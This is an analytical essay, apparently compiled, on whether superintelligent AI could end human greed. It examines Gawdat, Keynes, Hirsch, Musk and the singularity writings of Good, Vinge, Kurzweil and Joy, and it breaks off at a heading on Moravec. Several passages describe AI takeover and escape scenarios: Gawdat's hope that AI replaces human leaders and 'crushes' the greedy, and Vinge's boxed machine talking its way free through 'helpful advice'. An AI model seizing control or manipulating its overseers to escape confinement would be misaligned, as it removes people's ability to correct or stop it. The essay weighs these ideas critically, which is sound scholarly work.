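# Paradise or ruin after the singularity, and the claim that AI could remove human greed

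## What the claim says and what it assumes

A technological singularity is a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer what follows. Forecasters tend to predict that humanity will then either live in harmony and plenty, or die out or be ruled by the machines or the few people who own them. Those who predict harmony often also expect artificial intelligence (AI) to rid the world of moral failings such as greed, or at least of the damage greed does.

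### Gawdat's forecast

Mo Gawdat made that claim bluntly in August 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. According to *AI is gutting workforces* (Burleigh, 2025), Gawdat is a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, who worked in technology for 30 years and now writes books about AI. In the interview, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he forecast that people would cause "12 to 15 years" of dystopia, with a clear slide from 2027, and that AI would then end it and a utopia would follow.

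Gawdat argues that AI magnifies whatever its users already want. Because the users who matter are a few powerful people with bad values, he expects AI to magnify "the evil that men can do" for some years, bringing less freedom, mass unemployment, heavier surveillance and more war. Meanwhile, every company and state hands more decisions to machines, because it would lose to a rival that did so first. If China gives an AI control of its arsenal, America has to do the same. Eventually humans hand over every decision that matters. Gawdat expects this to rescue humanity, though many people who worry about AI would consider it the catastrophe. The only way to a better place, he said, is "for the evil people at the top to be replaced with AI". The powerful would not have to be persuaded to step down, because the competition that produces the dystopia would also remove them from control.

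Gawdat argues that AI would rule better than people because of what he calls the minimum energy principle. In physics, the principle of that name describes how systems settle into equilibrium; the extension to minds is his own. He says that intelligence brings order to chaos, and that the more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes in doing so. Killing a million people wastes energy, explosives, money and people, so he concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI will not do it. Steven Bartlett, the host, pointed out that an AI bent on efficiency might not want him to have children. Gawdat replied that nature makes abundance out of more life: tigers eat the weakest deer, the tigers' droppings feed the trees, and the deer eat the leaves. He also thinks that an AI ordered to wipe out most of humanity would come to see the objective as wrong.

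Gawdat imagines a utopia in which robots do the work, energy is nearly free, and "it costs nothing to make everything". The rich could keep their yachts and have more of them. He sees the obstacle as a "capitalist mindset", which he described as "hunger for power, greed, ego". Bartlett objected that these traits are inherent in humans. Gawdat disagreed, because he thinks most people want love, safety and a good meal. He blames the wish for more on manufacturers who, after the Second World War, had to persuade families who already had enough that they still lacked something.

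Gawdat was more hopeful about the near future in his 2021 book *Scary Smart*, when he still thought people could change course. He has not softened since the interview. In 2026 he told The Times that AI is magnifying a world already prone to dystopia and is "going to help greed", according to El HuffPost's *Un antiguo ejecutivo de Google X advierte sobre los próximos 15 años* (translated here from Spanish). When he returned to the podcast that June, The Diary Of A CEO advertised the episode by saying he "wants a machine smarter than all of humanity to take control".

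The futurist David Wood makes a milder version of the claim in *2026 in memes* (2026). He writes that rational argument and ethical advocacy will probably not be enough to overcome deep human tendencies towards greed, egotism, tribalism and the abuse of power, but that technology may help to "loosen the grip" of people's worse instincts. His examples range from music and hypnosis to nootropics (drugs meant to improve mental function), non-invasive brain stimulation and personalised AI assistants. Wood does not think machines will bring this about by themselves. He considers a global pause on new frontier models the only reliable route to a flourishing future, and if catastrophe comes he would blame misguided humans and misguided AI together.

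### Superintelligence and the two forecasts

The machines in Gawdat's utopia are superintelligences, systems that greatly exceed human ability in almost every intellectual field. He gives the usual account of how they arrive. Once an AI is a better engineer than any human, its owner will have it design the next AI, and competitors will do the same to avoid falling behind. Each generation then builds a more capable successor, and the engineers who nominally supervise the process start approving requests they cannot check. By Gawdat's account, his colleagues at Google used to do something similar, installing a new server wherever the software requested one. If the cycle keeps accelerating, the result is a singularity.

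Some researchers expect superintelligence without that sudden leap. According to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, fourteen of them at Google DeepMind define superintelligence as any system more capable than "large organisations of humans", and they expect a cascade of breakthroughs rather than an explosion. By their definition, superintelligence could exist for some time while people still more or less understood what was going on.

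The same person can take both forecasts seriously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea of extinction by AI into the mainstream with *Superintelligence* and later wrote *Deep Utopia*, about how good the future could be. He told The Independent that things might still go "catastrophically wrong between now and then". *Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the hopeful forecast has become rarer among people who work on AI safety as the technology has drawn nearer, partly because those who expect doom spend their effort on preventing it. *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. Gawdat is unusual in forecasting dystopia followed by utopia, though he hedges more than the headlines suggest. He answered "Either Star Trek or Star Wars" when Bartlett asked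 what life would look like in 30 years.

### Three things that people call greed

Gawdat treats several motives as one when he names the barrier to utopia, and most people who talk about greed do the same. Distinguishing them is useful because a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

Greed in the strict sense is a personal disposition, a lasting desire for more that getting more never satisfies. Bartlett described something like it in billionaires who keep accumulating wealth because they are really after status. He doubted that superintelligence would help, since people would still want power even if money were no longer scarce. Gawdat agreed that there would be more war.

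Unlike greed, ordinary self-interest can be satisfied. A person who wants a decent wage, a safe street and a good school, and who puts her own children before a stranger's, is looking after her interests, but at some point she has what she wanted. The majority Gawdat describes, who would happily give up the 60-hour week if they could spend the time with people they love, are self-interested in this limited way.

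Competition also forces acquisition on people who may not want it. Gawdat's best examples are Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He calls them "ethical, incredible humans at heart" but says they "have no choice". Pichai, he argues, must by law look after shareholder value, and so must keep advancing AI. Gawdat probably overstates the legal duty, as company law generally gives executives considerable discretion over how to serve shareholders. But the commercial pressure exists regardless of that duty. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and staff, and eventually its influence over how people use the technology.

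A rough way to distinguish greed from self-interest and competitive pressure is to imagine that everybody has been given enough. A self-interested person would stop trying to get more, a company under pressure would continue until its rivals stopped too, and a greedy person would continue regardless.

People without greed can still produce a greedy outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theorists' standard model of this, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two laboratories can each either develop AI carefully or race. Neither director cares about money or fame, but each trusts her own laboratory more than the other with a dangerous technology. She therefore scores the outcomes 4 if she races while the other is careful, 3 if both are careful, 1 if both race, and 0 if she is careful while the other races.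 Whatever the other laboratory does, she scores one point more by racing. So both race and score 1, when they could each have scored 3 by being careful.

Making the two directors less greedy would change nothing here, because neither is greedy. An enforceable agreement would change a great deal, because a penalty for racing lowers the 4 and the 1. Some changes of character would also help. If each director disliked taking advantage of a careful rival so much that her 4 fell below 3, her best response to a careful rival would be to be careful too. She would then be a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates when she expects others to, and the outcome would depend on what the two directors expected of each other. Gawdat sees at least part of this. He points to the limits states have placed on nuclear weapons and to CERN, the European physics laboratory run jointly by many countries, and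 he wants governments to set up a "CERN of AI" where nobody competes.

### Five routes

Proponents have suggested five ways AI might remove greed: by creating plenty, replacing humans with better beings, changing human biology, enforcing rules or governing, and giving advice.

In the argument from plenty, AI changes people's circumstances but not people themselves. If machines make goods almost free, the argument goes, nobody has a reason to grab or hoard them. Gawdat's free yachts and Elon Musk's promise of abundance for all are examples of this argument.

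The most drastic route is replacement, in which machines or remade descendants who lack greed take over from humans, either completely or only as the dominant intelligence on Earth. Wood hopes for a gentle form, in which people live alongside AIs that they would regard as "worthy successors to humanity" in the role of most capable intelligence.

Biological change alters people themselves through drugs, brain stimulation or genetic modification, with AI speeding up the research or tailoring the treatment. Philosophers call this moral bioenhancement. It is a form of moral enhancement, which means deliberately using technology to improve people's moral motives, judgement or conduct.

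A machine could also block greedy acts, or govern outright. Gawdat's forecast relies mainly on this kind of control. He expects that even in a world of plenty, a few people would insist on making money and would crush the rest, and he says "hopefully soon the AI will crush them". Such a machine could stop people from acting on their greed without making them less greedy. Critics object to the loss of freedom and to rule without consent.

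Advice is the least intrusive route. An artificial moral adviser is an AI system that helps a person decide what is right but leaves the decision to them. It might show someone how a purchase affects others, or remind them of standards they profess. The personalised assistants on Wood's list could work like this, although an assistant that steered its users without their noticing would be closer to enforcement.

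### The five premises

Whichever route its proponents prefer, the full claim that AI could cure greed and so bring about the harmonious future depends on five premises.

1. Greed is a main cause of the bad outcomes. Gawdat goes further and makes the mindset of greed and ego the only barrier to utopia. The rival explanation is the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma: much of the harm might come from competition among people with quite ordinary motives, and it would then survive a cure for greed.

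2. It is possible to reduce greed without losing what is valuable. Bartlett told Gawdat that his office in London exists because something in his ancestors drove them to "expand and conquer and accomplish". Gawdat put that drive down to "media brainwashing". Behind the exchange lies the question of whether ambition and greed come apart, and whether people would keep the freedom to make their own mistakes.

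3. AI would supply the means. Hassabis recalled that the original plan for DeepMind was to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else", as McDowell (2026) reports from a conversation at Stanford, and greed would presumably fall under everything else. But AI has to add something here, because taxes, laws, moral education and religion have been at work on greed for a long time without it.

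4. AI and its owners would have that aim. This is really two conditions, since a well-meaning machine may have a greedy owner and a well-meaning owner may lose control of the machine. Gawdat himself fears the owners more. The danger, in his words as Infobae's *Un ex directivo de Google advirtió sobre la concentración de poder* (2026) gives them in Spanish, is that a powerful minority will use AI for its own benefit or for social control. He trusts the machines to outgrow such people, and he is building a matchmaking service, Emma.Love, partly to teach AI systems what humans care about.

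5. The change would last, and people could bring it about legitimately. A treatment can wear off, a new generation can learn to want more, and a benevolent ruler can change or break down. As for legitimacy, Bartlett asked whether people were going to elect AI leaders to make their decisions for them, and Gawdat said that he saw no other choice. In his own account, though, the handover comes about because rival leaders are afraid of falling behind, and no vote is necessary.

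The claim needs all five premises to be true. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 per cent. They are probably not independent. For instance, an AI that aimed to free people from greed might also take more care over their consent, so the true figure could be higher.

The routes also depend on different assumptions. Plenty raises few worries about anyone's freedom, but it works only if people stop wanting more before the goods run out. Advice is easy to offer legitimately, but the people who most need it may be the least inclined to ask. Rule by machine doesn't require any change in human character, but it depends almost entirely on the machine's goals and on whether anyone could still remove it if those goals turned out to be wrong.

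## Whether plenty ends greed, from Keynes in 1930 to Musk in 2026

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the argument from plenty during the Great Depression, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that by 2030 living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, which takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. If there were no major wars and no large rise in population, he expected that people would by then have solved the economic problem, meaning the struggle for subsistence, or be close to solving it.

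### Keynes's two kinds of need

Keynes had an answer to the objection that people always want more. He divided needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs, such as wanting the biggest car in the street, only because satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. Keynes thought growth could satisfy the absolute needs, perhaps sooner than most people expected, and that people would then give their energy to other things. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise as everyone becomes better off.

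Keynes did not predict that greed would disappear. Many people would still "blindly pursue wealth", but everyone else would stop applauding them. He thought societies honour avarice because it is useful. People who save and invest far more than they will ever spend build up the capital that lifts everybody out of poverty, so others excuse their greed and tolerate unjust customs that help them accumulate. Once capital is abundant, there is no longer that reason to excuse them. People could then see the love of money for its own sake, rather than for what it buys, as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity" and a matter for specialists in mental disease. But he said avarice would have to remain a god for at least another hundred years, because the way out of poverty depended on it.

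The argument is weakest where it assumes that meeting people's material needs will change their morals. If relative needs grow as absolute needs shrink, people may go on admiring wealth because it now measures rank. Keynes worried more about boredom. He saw the idle rich of his day as an early example of the leisure that everyone else would later have, and thought most of them had failed "disastrously" at it. He thought three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week would share out the remaining work and keep people content.

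### Right about income, wrong about hours

*The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) compares Keynes's forecasts with British records from 1931 to 2011. Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century* gives an income figure for the United States, and Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* gives one for Switzerland.

| Measure | Keynes's forecast for 2030 | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
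| Income per person, Britain | 4 to 8 times the 1930 level | 5.15 times the 1931 level by 2011 | Crafts |
| Income per person, United States | 4 to 8 times the 1930 level | 7.3 times by 2022 | Econlib |
| Income per person, Switzerland | 4 to 8 times the 1930 level | About 6 times | Avenir Suisse |
| British men's paid work | 780 hours a year | 2,500 hours in 1931, 1,840 in 2011 | Crafts |
| British men's waking hours outside paid work, before retirement | Up 52 per cent | Up 20 per cent by 2011 | Crafts |

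The income forecast came true despite a world war and a large rise in population, both of which Keynes had assumed would not happen. But British men cut their working hours by only about a quarter in 80 years, while Keynes had expected a cut of two-thirds in 100.

Crafts offers a less damning explanation for the missing leisure than an endless desire for more. Men took much of their extra free time in retirement, and they had to keep working in middle age to pay for it. A 20-year-old British man could expect fewer than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than 16 in 2011, mostly because people were living longer. Counted over a whole adult life, his waking hours outside paid work rose by 58 per cent, slightly more than the 53 per cent that Crafts derives from Keynes's assumptions. Some of the gain went on housework, and leisure alone rose by about 42 per cent, probably less than Keynes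 would have expected.

Economists also offer other explanations, including that new products create new wants, advertising changes tastes, people try to keep up with their neighbours, and higher wages make an hour off more expensive. *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2019), which reuses Keynes's title, accepts that relative wants are a major issue but denies that they can be the full explanation. It also describes the view of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators that people notice how the rich live but overlook the extra work, commuting and stress that a higher income brings.

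One of Crafts's findings is harder to explain by need. In 1974, highly educated British men did less paid work than men with little education, averaging 320 minutes a day compared with 356. By 2014 the highly educated men did more, 332 minutes compared with 318, even though they could best afford leisure. They had longer retirements to pay for and perhaps more interesting jobs, but some may also have been competing for things that economic growth cannot supply.

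### Goods that growth cannot multiply

In his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the British economist Fred Hirsch built the main objection to Keynes on that possibility. He coined the term "positional good", which now usually means a good whose value depends on others having less of it, such as status or the best view. In the chapter "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", he argued that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership.

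Suppose, for example, that 1,000 families would like to live on a quiet lake with room for 100 houses, and that each would pay up to four years' income for one. The 100th richest family earns £100,000 a year and the 101st earns £99,000. If the houses go to the highest bidders, the richest 100 families get them, at a price between £396,000, the most the 101st family will pay, and £400,000, the most the 100th will pay.

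Now suppose superintelligent machines raise every income tenfold while the prices of ordinary goods stay the same. The 100th family earns £1 million and the 101st earns £990,000, so the price of a home by the lake settles between £3.96 million and £4 million. The same 100 of the 1,000 families live there as before.

The price might well rise more than tenfold. Families who already have all the food, cars and holidays they want have little else to spend their money on, so they might offer six years' income for a house instead of four. The price would then be nearly £6 million, or 15 times its starting level. Building 900 more houses would not help much, because the lake would no longer be quiet.

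The families in the example need not be greedy or care about status, since they may simply like swimming. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that most later writers have missed this part of Hirsch's thinking. On Tyssedal's reading, Hirsch counted as positional any scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly so, including Old Master paintings, top jobs and land by the sea, whether people want it for its own sake or to outshine others. Competition for such goods also tends to be wasteful. If the 101st family works longer and earns an extra £2,000, it overtakes the 100th, which then has to work longer to win its house back. Both families end up with less free time and still only one house between them. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and it may explain why people never took some of the leisure Keynes expected.

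Hirsch's critics thought he had claimed too much. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, attacked the idea that growth is nothing more than inflation in the price of scarce positional goods. The example supports Gershuny, because the 900 families without a lakeside house are still far richer in everything else. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Norway's statistical office, argues that as people grow richer, they may value status more relative to ordinary goods, but status also becomes more expensive, which may put off enough people to cancel the effect. So there is no reason to assume in advance that a richer society will chase status more.

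Technology can also turn some positional goods into ordinary ones. Tyssedal notes that the limit on supply may hold only in the short or medium term, since people can build another road or return farmland to nature. A superintelligence might dig a second lake, or simulate one so well that few people would care about the difference.

Plenty can therefore satisfy any desire for things that machines can copy, such as food, warmth, medicine, transport and most comforts. It might satisfy the desire for quiet lakes, depending on how good the machines are. It cannot satisfy everyone who wants to be first, own the original, belong to an exclusive club or give other people orders, because one person's success requires someone else to go without. By definition, it also cannot satisfy greed in the strict sense. At most, plenty could make greed rarer or less harmful to others.

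### How many people prefer rank to riches

In work published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to measure how much people care about their position relative to others. They gave a 12-question survey to 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. Each question offered a choice between having twice as much of something as other people and having double that amount but less than everyone else. For income, the choice was between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 48 per cent of respondents turned down the higher income because it came with a lower rank.

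Whether plenty ends greed depends on the good. The Overcoming Bias post *Mea Culpa* collects several later studies. In a random sample of Swedes, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found that income and cars were highly positional on average, meaning that their value depended heavily on how they compared with what others had, while leisure and car safety were not. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found that people cared more about relative position in houses and cars than in holidays and insurance, though it mattered somewhat in all four. If this pattern holds generally, a society that took its gains from AI as free time would probably have less rivalry than one that took them as income.

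Whether plenty ends greed also depends on the country. Shigeoka and Yamada's *Income-comparison Attitudes in the US and the UK* (2016) found that British respondents compared their incomes with others' more than Americans did. This suggests the habit of comparison is not simply fixed in human nature, and that customs or institutions might weaken it.

These surveys ask about imaginary worlds, and respondents who choose to give up half their income don't actually lose it. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* contends that the responses depend on how researchers construct the survey and how much the respondents know. It argues that people making real choices show an interest in real income rather than relative income. A preference for rank is also not necessarily greed. A respondent might expect to bid against the others for a house, so choosing the lower income with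 the higher rank could be sensible, and she might be content once she had the house. Still, if a modest minority would give up income for rank, a general rise in income will leave them wanting rank, which it cannot provide.

### Whether wealth makes people more selfish

Plenty would not end greed if getting richer made people greedier. In 2012 the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues published seven studies suggesting that richer people behave worse. Anjana Balakrishnan and colleagues summarise them in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*. In two of the studies, people of higher social class were more likely to break the law while driving. In the others, they were more likely to make unethical decisions, take valued goods, lie in a negotiation, cheat to improve their chances of winning, and endorse unethical behaviour.

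In the last study, Piff's team prompted some participants to think about the benefits of acting greedily. After this prompt, lower-class participants were about as willing to behave unethically as higher-class ones. This fits the idea that richer people behaved worse because they viewed greed more favorably, and that poorer people would behave similarly if they shared that view.

*A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* describes the theory behind this research, which is that people with little money know they have to rely on others, so they pay closer attention to other people and treat them better. This theory gives a reason to doubt that plenty will make people kinder, since a machine that met everyone's needs would remove that reliance and perhaps some of the kindness too.

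The findings have not held up well. Balakrishnan and colleagues repeated the greed experiment four times and found that the prompt made almost no difference to the gap between classes. Piff and colleagues then pointed out an error in the replication analysis that had reversed the direction of some other results. Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017) corrected the error in *Corrigendum* and reported that the near-zero result for the greed prompt still stood.

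A larger project, *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, covered the United States, France, Switzerland and India. It found no evidence that people of higher class were more likely to deceive the other side in a hypothetical negotiation, and in most samples they were less likely to. It also did not find that they behaved worse for their own gain than for other people's. It replicated earlier findings that people of higher class generally feel more contentment and pride.

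Research from Europe even suggests the opposite. *Does economic inequality moderate the effect of class on prosocial behavior?* reviews experiments in which participants could give money to an anonymous stranger. Doctors gave more than nurses and nursing students did, and German pupils at better schools gave more than pupils at worse ones. In large social surveys, people of higher social class also gave a larger share of their income to charity and were more likely to volunteer.

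These results make it doubtful that wealth corrupts people, at least in any simple way, but they do not show that wealth cures greed either. They all come from comparing richer and poorer members of the same society, so they cannot separate the effect of having more from the effect of having more than others. The forecasts of Keynes and today's AI optimists are about everyone becoming richer at once.

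### Musk's abundance and Rafizadeh's reply

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes the best-known version of the forecast today. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* (2026) quotes him from a webcast at the annual conference of Baron Capital, an investment firm: "Super intelligence will saturate all human needs by far." He said it would build a castle "as a side project" for anyone who wanted one. He also predicted a "universal extremely high income" and better medical care for everyone than the best available now.

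Musk wrote on X that saving for the distant future is "pointless with the advent of super intelligent abundance", according to Pavithran's *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* (Gulf News, October 2026). In January he had said on a podcast that nobody would need to save for retirement if his predictions about AI came true. In a discussion with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, he said that money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future". In April he proposed a "universal high income", paid directly to citizens by governments, to deal with unemployment caused by AI.

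Musk's case is strongest for what Keynes called absolute needs. If machines can make almost anything from cheap energy and materials, and their owners share what they produce, there is no obvious reason why anyone should go without food, shelter or medicine. The castle is a harder case. A superintelligence could perhaps build one for everyone who wanted it, but it could not put them all on the same hill, and a castle would not impress neighbours who all had their own.

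The claim about money is weaker still. A universal high income is paid in money, so the two forecasts can both be right only if they describe different stages. More importantly, money determines who gets the things that not everyone can have. Without it, people would need another way to choose the 100 families by the lake, such as a lottery, a waiting list, inheritance or the favour of an official. A lottery would leave the greedy with nothing to accumulate, unless they could buy other people's tickets. Under the other arrangements they would pursue connections or office instead of money, which might be worse, because buying something from a stranger at least doesn't require anyone to obey.

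The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh replied to forecasts like Musk's in Arab News in October 2026. He accepts more of them than most critics do, and thinks that superintelligence and robots can almost certainly meet everyone's basic needs. He also thinks governments or companies will have to pay people some form of dividend, if only because a society where many people have no income would break down. But "Greed is not switched off by abundance," he writes. A person with free housing, transport, healthcare and entertainment may still want a larger house, a rarer experience, more influence, or more than the neighbours have. He expects social media to keep showing people what others have, and those who still chase power and wealth to keep measuring success by money. Giving greedy people everything, he argues, often makes them want more.

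Rafizadeh offers no data for that last point, and research on social class lends it little support. His broader argument is still sound, because it follows from what greed is. He concludes that contentment is a skill people have to learn through education, culture and personal practice. He observes that some billionaires are restless while some people of modest means are at peace.

Rafizadeh is less persuasive against Keynes than against Musk. Keynes agreed that some people would go on pursuing wealth, and predicted only that the rest would stop admiring them. To refute him, Rafizadeh would have to show that greedy people would remain numerous or powerful enough to matter. His one reason for thinking so is that profit and competition drive the companies building the machines. Keynes said little about how his rich society would divide its wealth. *The End of History?* (Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar,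 2024) argues that dividing wealth would become the central economic problem after a singularity, because machines would have settled what to produce and how to produce it.

### The case for removing want

The best case for plenty does not depend on curing greed, because much of what looks like greed is fear. People accumulate wealth because they may lose a job, fall ill or outlive their savings, and this can be hard to distinguish from greed.

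Judging by British figures, this motive is strong. A man who reached 65 in 1931 could expect to live another 11.4 years, compared with 18.3 years for a man who reached 65 in 2011. Crafts calculates that the later man needed about 1.6 times as much wealth to maintain the same standard of living throughout retirement. Taking time off during a career is also expensive. British women in their early sixties have about a third of the private pension wealth that men have, and interruptions to full-time work account for nearly half of the gap. If people could rely on a good income for life, many would have no reason to keep accumulating wealth, and Musk's remark about retirement would be roughly right for them.

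Security would also weaken the hold that greedy people have over everyone else. An employer cannot use the fear of hunger to make someone accept bad treatment if she will eat with or without the job. An essay written in November 2023, in a report by Imagining the Digital Future, argues that abundance would end the contests in which one person can live only at another's expense. Competition would become one way of life among many. As possessions stopped conferring status, people might win admiration by caring for others or giving away works of art. Status would still be scarce, since not everyone can be the most admired nurse or painter, but people who compete to be generous leave others better off. The same essay describes a world in which the powerful keep what AI produces for themselves.

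Some evidence counts against Keynes's fear that people would be miserable without work. In British surveys from 2011 to 2015, which Crafts cites, people aged 65 rated their life satisfaction at an average of 7.8 out of 10, and people aged 70 at 7.85, both higher than at any age between 20 and 65. Retired people are an imperfect guide, because most of them have a working life to look back on and friends who are also retired. But if Keynes was right about the idle rich of 1930, retired people have done better with leisure than they did.

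All of this depends on whether people trust the plenty to last. People who save out of fear will not stop when the first dividend arrives. They will wonder whether the next government could cancel it and what they would live on then. Until they have a good answer, they will probably keep saving, however cheap robots have made goods.

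## How one argument produced two forecasts, 1965 to 2005

Musk's castles and Gawdat's machine rulers both assume a superintelligence. The usual reason for expecting one comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Turing had warned in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and should be expected to take control at some stage. Good proposed a mechanism by which machines could surpass us.

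### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Some of these would be more intelligent than the machine that designed them, and could design more intelligent machines in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which he concluded would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

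A machine that meets the definition would cause an intelligence explosion only if the gains from each new design did not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design a successor that is 10 per cent more capable, and each later design takes half as long as the one before. If every generation adds another 10 per cent, the machines' ability grows without limit within two years. If each gain is only half the previous one, their ability levels off over the same period at about 21 per cent above the first machine's.

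The machine must also be willing to build a successor. Good (1962) had already noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. So Good did not assume that great intelligence would make a machine unselfish or peaceful.

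His condition about docility is odd because people would rely on the machine to teach them how to control it, so it would have to cooperate before anyone could make it do so. A docile machine would also obey a greedy owner.

If Good was right, the machine would be immensely powerful, but his argument doesn't establish what it would do with that power. A machine that could design a cure for every disease could presumably design new diseases too. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that whether the explosion led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He added that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. People who forecast paradise and people who forecast extinction have to make opposite assumptions about whether anyone will manage this.

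Good wanted people to build the machine anyway. According to an extract on Gizmodo, writers who quote his 1965 paper usually leave out the condition that the machine be docile and the opening sentence, in which he claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

### Vinge's two endings

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did most to popularise the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He admitted that it might never arrive, because if single brain cells compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware might stop improving before it matched the brain.

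But if a singularity was possible, he thought competition would bring it about. Every advance in automation gives such an economic, military or artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also did not expect people to keep the machine confined. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, each of their days would give it the equivalent of about 2,700 years to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Strict rules built into its mind would make it less able than unrestricted machines, and competition would favour those machines.

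Vinge then wrote that humans might go extinct, though this was perhaps not the most frightening possibility. Superhuman minds might keep minds of roughly human ability as components. Some of these might do nothing but process signals, while others might be human-like but with a dedication that "would put them in a mental hospital" today. At best, humans would become their own successors and would be kind to those who stayed as they were. People could live as long as the universe lasted, but he thought a mind would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and might end up feeling little kinship with the person it had once been.

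Vinge recalled that Good had once proposed a rule for superior minds: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge called the idea wonderful but said its payoff was hard to spell out. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has a reason to cooperate because the other can retaliate. Humans could not retaliate against a superintelligence, so it would need some other reason to treat them well, such as sympathy or the fear of meeting something stronger than itself.

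Vinge came closest to the claim about greed when he compared AI with what he called intelligence amplification, making people cleverer through networks and direct links to computers. He had hoped that amplification would be safer, but he ended up unsure because humans carry "millions of years of evolutionary baggage" that makes them regard competition as deadly. He thought a creature built from nothing "might possibly" be more benign than one based on "fang and talon". This modest hope fits poorly with his own prediction that competition between humans would favour the more dangerous machines.

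### Kurzweil's merger and Joy's warning

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more confident because he expected people and machines to merge. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he dated the singularity to 2045, reasoning mainly that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps engineers build the next. He argued that the resulting intelligence would reflect human values, rather than being alien or hostile, because it would exist in human bodies and brains.

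A person who copied his mind into a machine would copy his greed along with his other values, and near-immortality would give him longer to accumulate wealth. Someone would have to decide to leave the greed out, and the greediest people might be the least willing to do that.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in 1998 in a hotel bar, where Kurzweil gave him part of an earlier book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls feeling sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. His main reason was self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine could copy itself and get out of control. He also noted that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, whereas small groups might be able to misuse the new technologies with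 knowledge alone. After a career spent struggling to make software reliable, he also thought engineers overestimated their ability to design.

The two men differed more in mood than in their odds. By Joy's account, Kurzweil put humanity's chance of "making it through" at better than even, and admitted that people had always accused him of optimism. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Joy cites for the opposing view, put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more. Both estimates could be right, since a 40 per cent risk of extinction would fit either one.

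Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski imagined people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until society was too complex to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. Gawdat predicts nearly the same process but calls it a rescue. In Kaczynski's other scenario, a small elite would keep control of the machines. If its members were kind, they would meet everyone's physical needs and engineer people to lose their drive for power or to spend it on a harmless hobby. Gawdat's listeners might welcome that change, but Kaczynski wrote that such people, though they might be happy, would have the status of "domestic animals".

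Joy wanted people to give up research into the most dangerous technologies, which he called relinquishment. His precedent was America's decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the international convention of 1972 that followed. He conceded that such an agreement would be harder to verify for technologies with large commercial markets, and that inspections would leave companies with less secrecy and individuals with less privacy. A reply published that May, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had thought about the dangers for years. Vinge's argument about competition partly supports the first criticism, because a country that relinquishes AI leaves it to the others. The ban on biological weapons shows that states can sometimes agree, but nobody stood to make large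 profits from those weapons.

Joy also thought moral change had to come before the machines. He blamed the race on "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need to know", which covers both greed and competitive pressure. He drew on the French writer Jacques Attali and the Dalai Lama to propose a utopia founded on altruism in place of Kurzweil's near-immortality. He thought people needed more collective wisdom to handle the technology safely, which would mean they can't wait for the technology to make them wise.

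### Moravec's machine descendants

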